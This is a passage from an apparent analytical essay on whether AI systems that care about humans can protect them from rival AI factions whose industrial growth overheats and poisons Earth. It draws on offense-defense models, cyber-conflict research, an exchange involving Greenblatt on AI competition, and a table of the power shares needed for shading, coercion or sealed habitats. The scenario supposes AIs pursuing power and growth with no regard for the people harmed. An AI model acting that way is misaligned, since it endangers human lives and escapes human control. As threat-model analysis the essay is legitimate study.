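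Layered defenses don't help the minority with the main problem, heat, because heat doesn't have to get past any layers before it harms people. They could help against poison. Inspectors could notice a factory that makes it, the minority could disable the factory before it releases anything, and sealed habitats could filter the air. But Lohn's calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. If the inspection system and the air filters run on the same software, one flaw could disable both, so two layers would be hardly better than one.

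### How the balance changes as both sides grow

The size of a conflict can change who wins it, even if both sides grow equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe show this with a simple model of an invasion. An attacker and a defender have armies of equal size, and the attacker can strike at one of ten points along a front. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through, and no more than one unit of troops fits at any point.

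In the model, when each side has one unit of troops, the attacker sends its whole army against a tenth of a unit at one point, and 0.8 units break through. If both armies grow to two units, 1.2 units break through. But if both grow to five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't bring more than one unit to any point.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern when an attacker searches a computer system for flaws to exploit and a defender searches it for flaws to fix. Suppose the system has ten flaws. If each side searches hard enough to find one, the attacker will have found, on average, 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5, but if each finds all ten, the attacker has none left to exploit. They call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which more investment first helps the attacker exploit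 gaps and then lets the defender close them. They doubt that missile defense works this way but think that defense against drone swarms might.

Parts of the minority's task fit this pattern well. Earth has a limited area where a polluter can hide an industrial plant, so a minority with enough resources could watch all of it. A sunshade's software has a limited number of flaws, at least until somebody changes it. If the minority can survive the early years, when it can guard only some of these weak points, growth may make this part of the defense easier.

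Waste heat behaves in the opposite way. If the polluters and the minority both double in size, the heat and the shade both double, and neither side gains an advantage. Once the shade dims sunlight to the limit that plants can stand, no amount of wealth helps and the balance favors the polluters completely, so waiting for growth to solve the problem would be a mistake.

Most recent research on AI and the offense-defense balance is about cyberattacks, which matter here because a sunshade, an inspection network and a sealed city all depend on software. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considered how better AI would affect each. Attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike. Defenders can design their own networks, watch what happens inside them and prepare backups. Lohn concludes that there is no single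 answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders.

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, lean somewhat more toward the view that attackers have the advantage. They argue that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything, and that the difference grows with the number of things to protect. They add that the same AI can favor attack in one field and defense in another. Their point about coordination suggests that sealed habitats would be easier for the minority to protect than a whole planet, because they contain far fewer things to guard.

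Some targets are safe today only because attacking them isn't worth the trouble. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, describe companies with old software and few security staff that have escaped attack because skilled hackers are scarce. In a UK government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. AI reduces the effort each attack takes, so attackers can target these companies too. The same could happen to a remote human settlement that relied on being too unimportant to attack. Murphy and Stone also note that real systems keep changing and that repairs can introduce new flaws, so an economy that constantly rewrites its software may never reach the safe stage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

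When attacks are cheap, quick repair may be a better investment for defenders than finding weaknesses beforehand. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who decides how much to spend on each and an attacker who then decides how hard to try. When attacks are very cheap, the defender's best plan puts all the additional money into repair. This plan cuts the time the system spends compromised by about 60% and the defender's total costs by 38%, compared with a plan that only improves the search for weaknesses. Faster repair also discourages attacks, since an attacker gains less from a brief break-in.

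This supports keeping spare shades ready in space and extra oxygen in every habitat. However, repair only helps if people survive until it is finished. The minority can replace a broken shade within months without losing many lives, but it can't undo a poisoning, so it would still have to prevent those attacks.

### How protection shrinks the minority

A minority whose share of total power is large enough at the start may not keep a large enough share, because every kind of protection, like enforcement, slows its growth. Suppose the minority continuously diverts a tenth of its growth to protection, while the polluters reinvest everything. It then grows 10% more slowly and doubles nine times while they double ten times. This halves its size relative to theirs, so a minority that began with a tenth of total power now has about 5%. If the polluters double every year and the minority instead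 sets aside a tenth of its growth at the end of each year, it loses about 40% of its relative size over the ten years.

After nine doublings, the friendly minority is still 512 times as large as when it started. That growth helps it feed eight billion people, but doesn't help it shade Earth to offset the polluters' heat or match their weapons.

The more protection costs, the faster the minority shrinks. Suppose shade costs a fraction *c* of what the polluters invest in new plants. As waste heat grows tenfold, from the 1% line to the 10% line, the ratio of the minority's power to the polluters' falls by *c* × ln 10, or about 2.3*c*. If *c* is a hundredth, a minority that starts with a tenth of total power still has about 8% at the end. But if launches cost $1,500 a kilogram, roughly today's price, *c* is about a sixth for the heavier kind of shade, and the minority would have nothing left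 before waste heat had gone through a third of the doublings between the two lines.

This matters for the dispute over whether competition eliminates AIs that care about humans. In an online exchange, Greenblatt argued that it need not, because an AI that cares about humans can pursue long-run power as well as its rivals can. His critic worried about short-sighted early AIs, and added that the more generations of them there are before patient ones appear, the more concern for humans may disappear.

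Greenblatt then clarified that he was claiming only that AIs which care about long-run power would not disappear. He expected that if competition continued forever, all surviving AIs would at least act as though they wanted power. He also noted that AIs can preserve their values much more easily than people could in the past, which makes a patient AI less likely to lose its concern for humans by accident.

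His argument works well for an AI that can delay helping humans. Such an AI can compete as ruthlessly as its rivals for a century and then give humans a billionth of what it has won. But people need a livable climate throughout that century, so an AI that wants to keep them alive has to spend resources while it is still competing, when those resources matter most. It could wait only if it were content to bring humans back later from frozen embryos or brain scans.

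An AI that cares about humans therefore falls behind its competitors only to the extent that it uses resources to protect them before the competition ends. If providing shade reduces the minority's growth by a few percent, other differences between the AIs will probably matter more. If protection takes half of its growth, the minority completes five doublings while the polluters complete ten, and its size relative to theirs falls to a thirty-second of what it was. An agreement that makes all AIs contribute to protection in proportion to their size avoids this, because none of them then falls behind.

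### What each course would take

In the shares below, the minority can spend up to half of its growth, energy or steel on protection. For shade, it must therefore still be at least 2*c* times the polluters' size at the 10% line. It loses another 2.3*c* before then, so it must start at about 4.3*c* times their size. To supply all the extra effort of moving industry into space, the minority needs a share of *x*/(*x* + 0.5), where *x* is the extra effort that building there takes.

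The shares for coercion come from the contest formula, with both sides putting the same fraction of their power into the conflict. They don't include the risk that a polluter retaliates against humans. The shares for habitats are the most likely to be too low, because they cover construction but not defense and depend on the minority growing as fast as the polluters while giving up half its steel.

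| Course | Share of total power needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pay polluters to move into space together | Under 1%, plus enough force to prevent robbery | Nearly all of them join, bear most of the cost themselves and trust promises of future resources |
| Pay the whole extra cost of the move | 11% | Building in space takes 6% more effort than on Earth |
| | 67% | It takes twice the effort |
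| Coerce all polluters at once | 3 to 8% | 90% chance of winning a single contest; defense is 100 times cheaper than attack |
| | 23 to 47% | The same, but defense is 10 times cheaper |
| | 75 to 90% | The same, but defense and attack cost the same |
| Shade Earth until waste heat reaches the 10% line | 4% | Launches cost $50 a kilogram, and nobody attacks the shade |
| | 42% | Launches cost $1,500 a kilogram, and nobody attacks the shade |
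| Remove the polluters' carbon dioxide | 5% | Today's fuels, and removal at the theoretical minimum of energy |
| | 50% | Today's fuels, and removal with existing methods |
| House all eight billion people in sealed habitats | 20% | Ready when waste heat reaches 5% of absorbed sunlight; 10 tonnes of steel per person |
| | 10% | Ready only at the 10% line |
| House 100 million people | About 1% | Ready at the 1% line |
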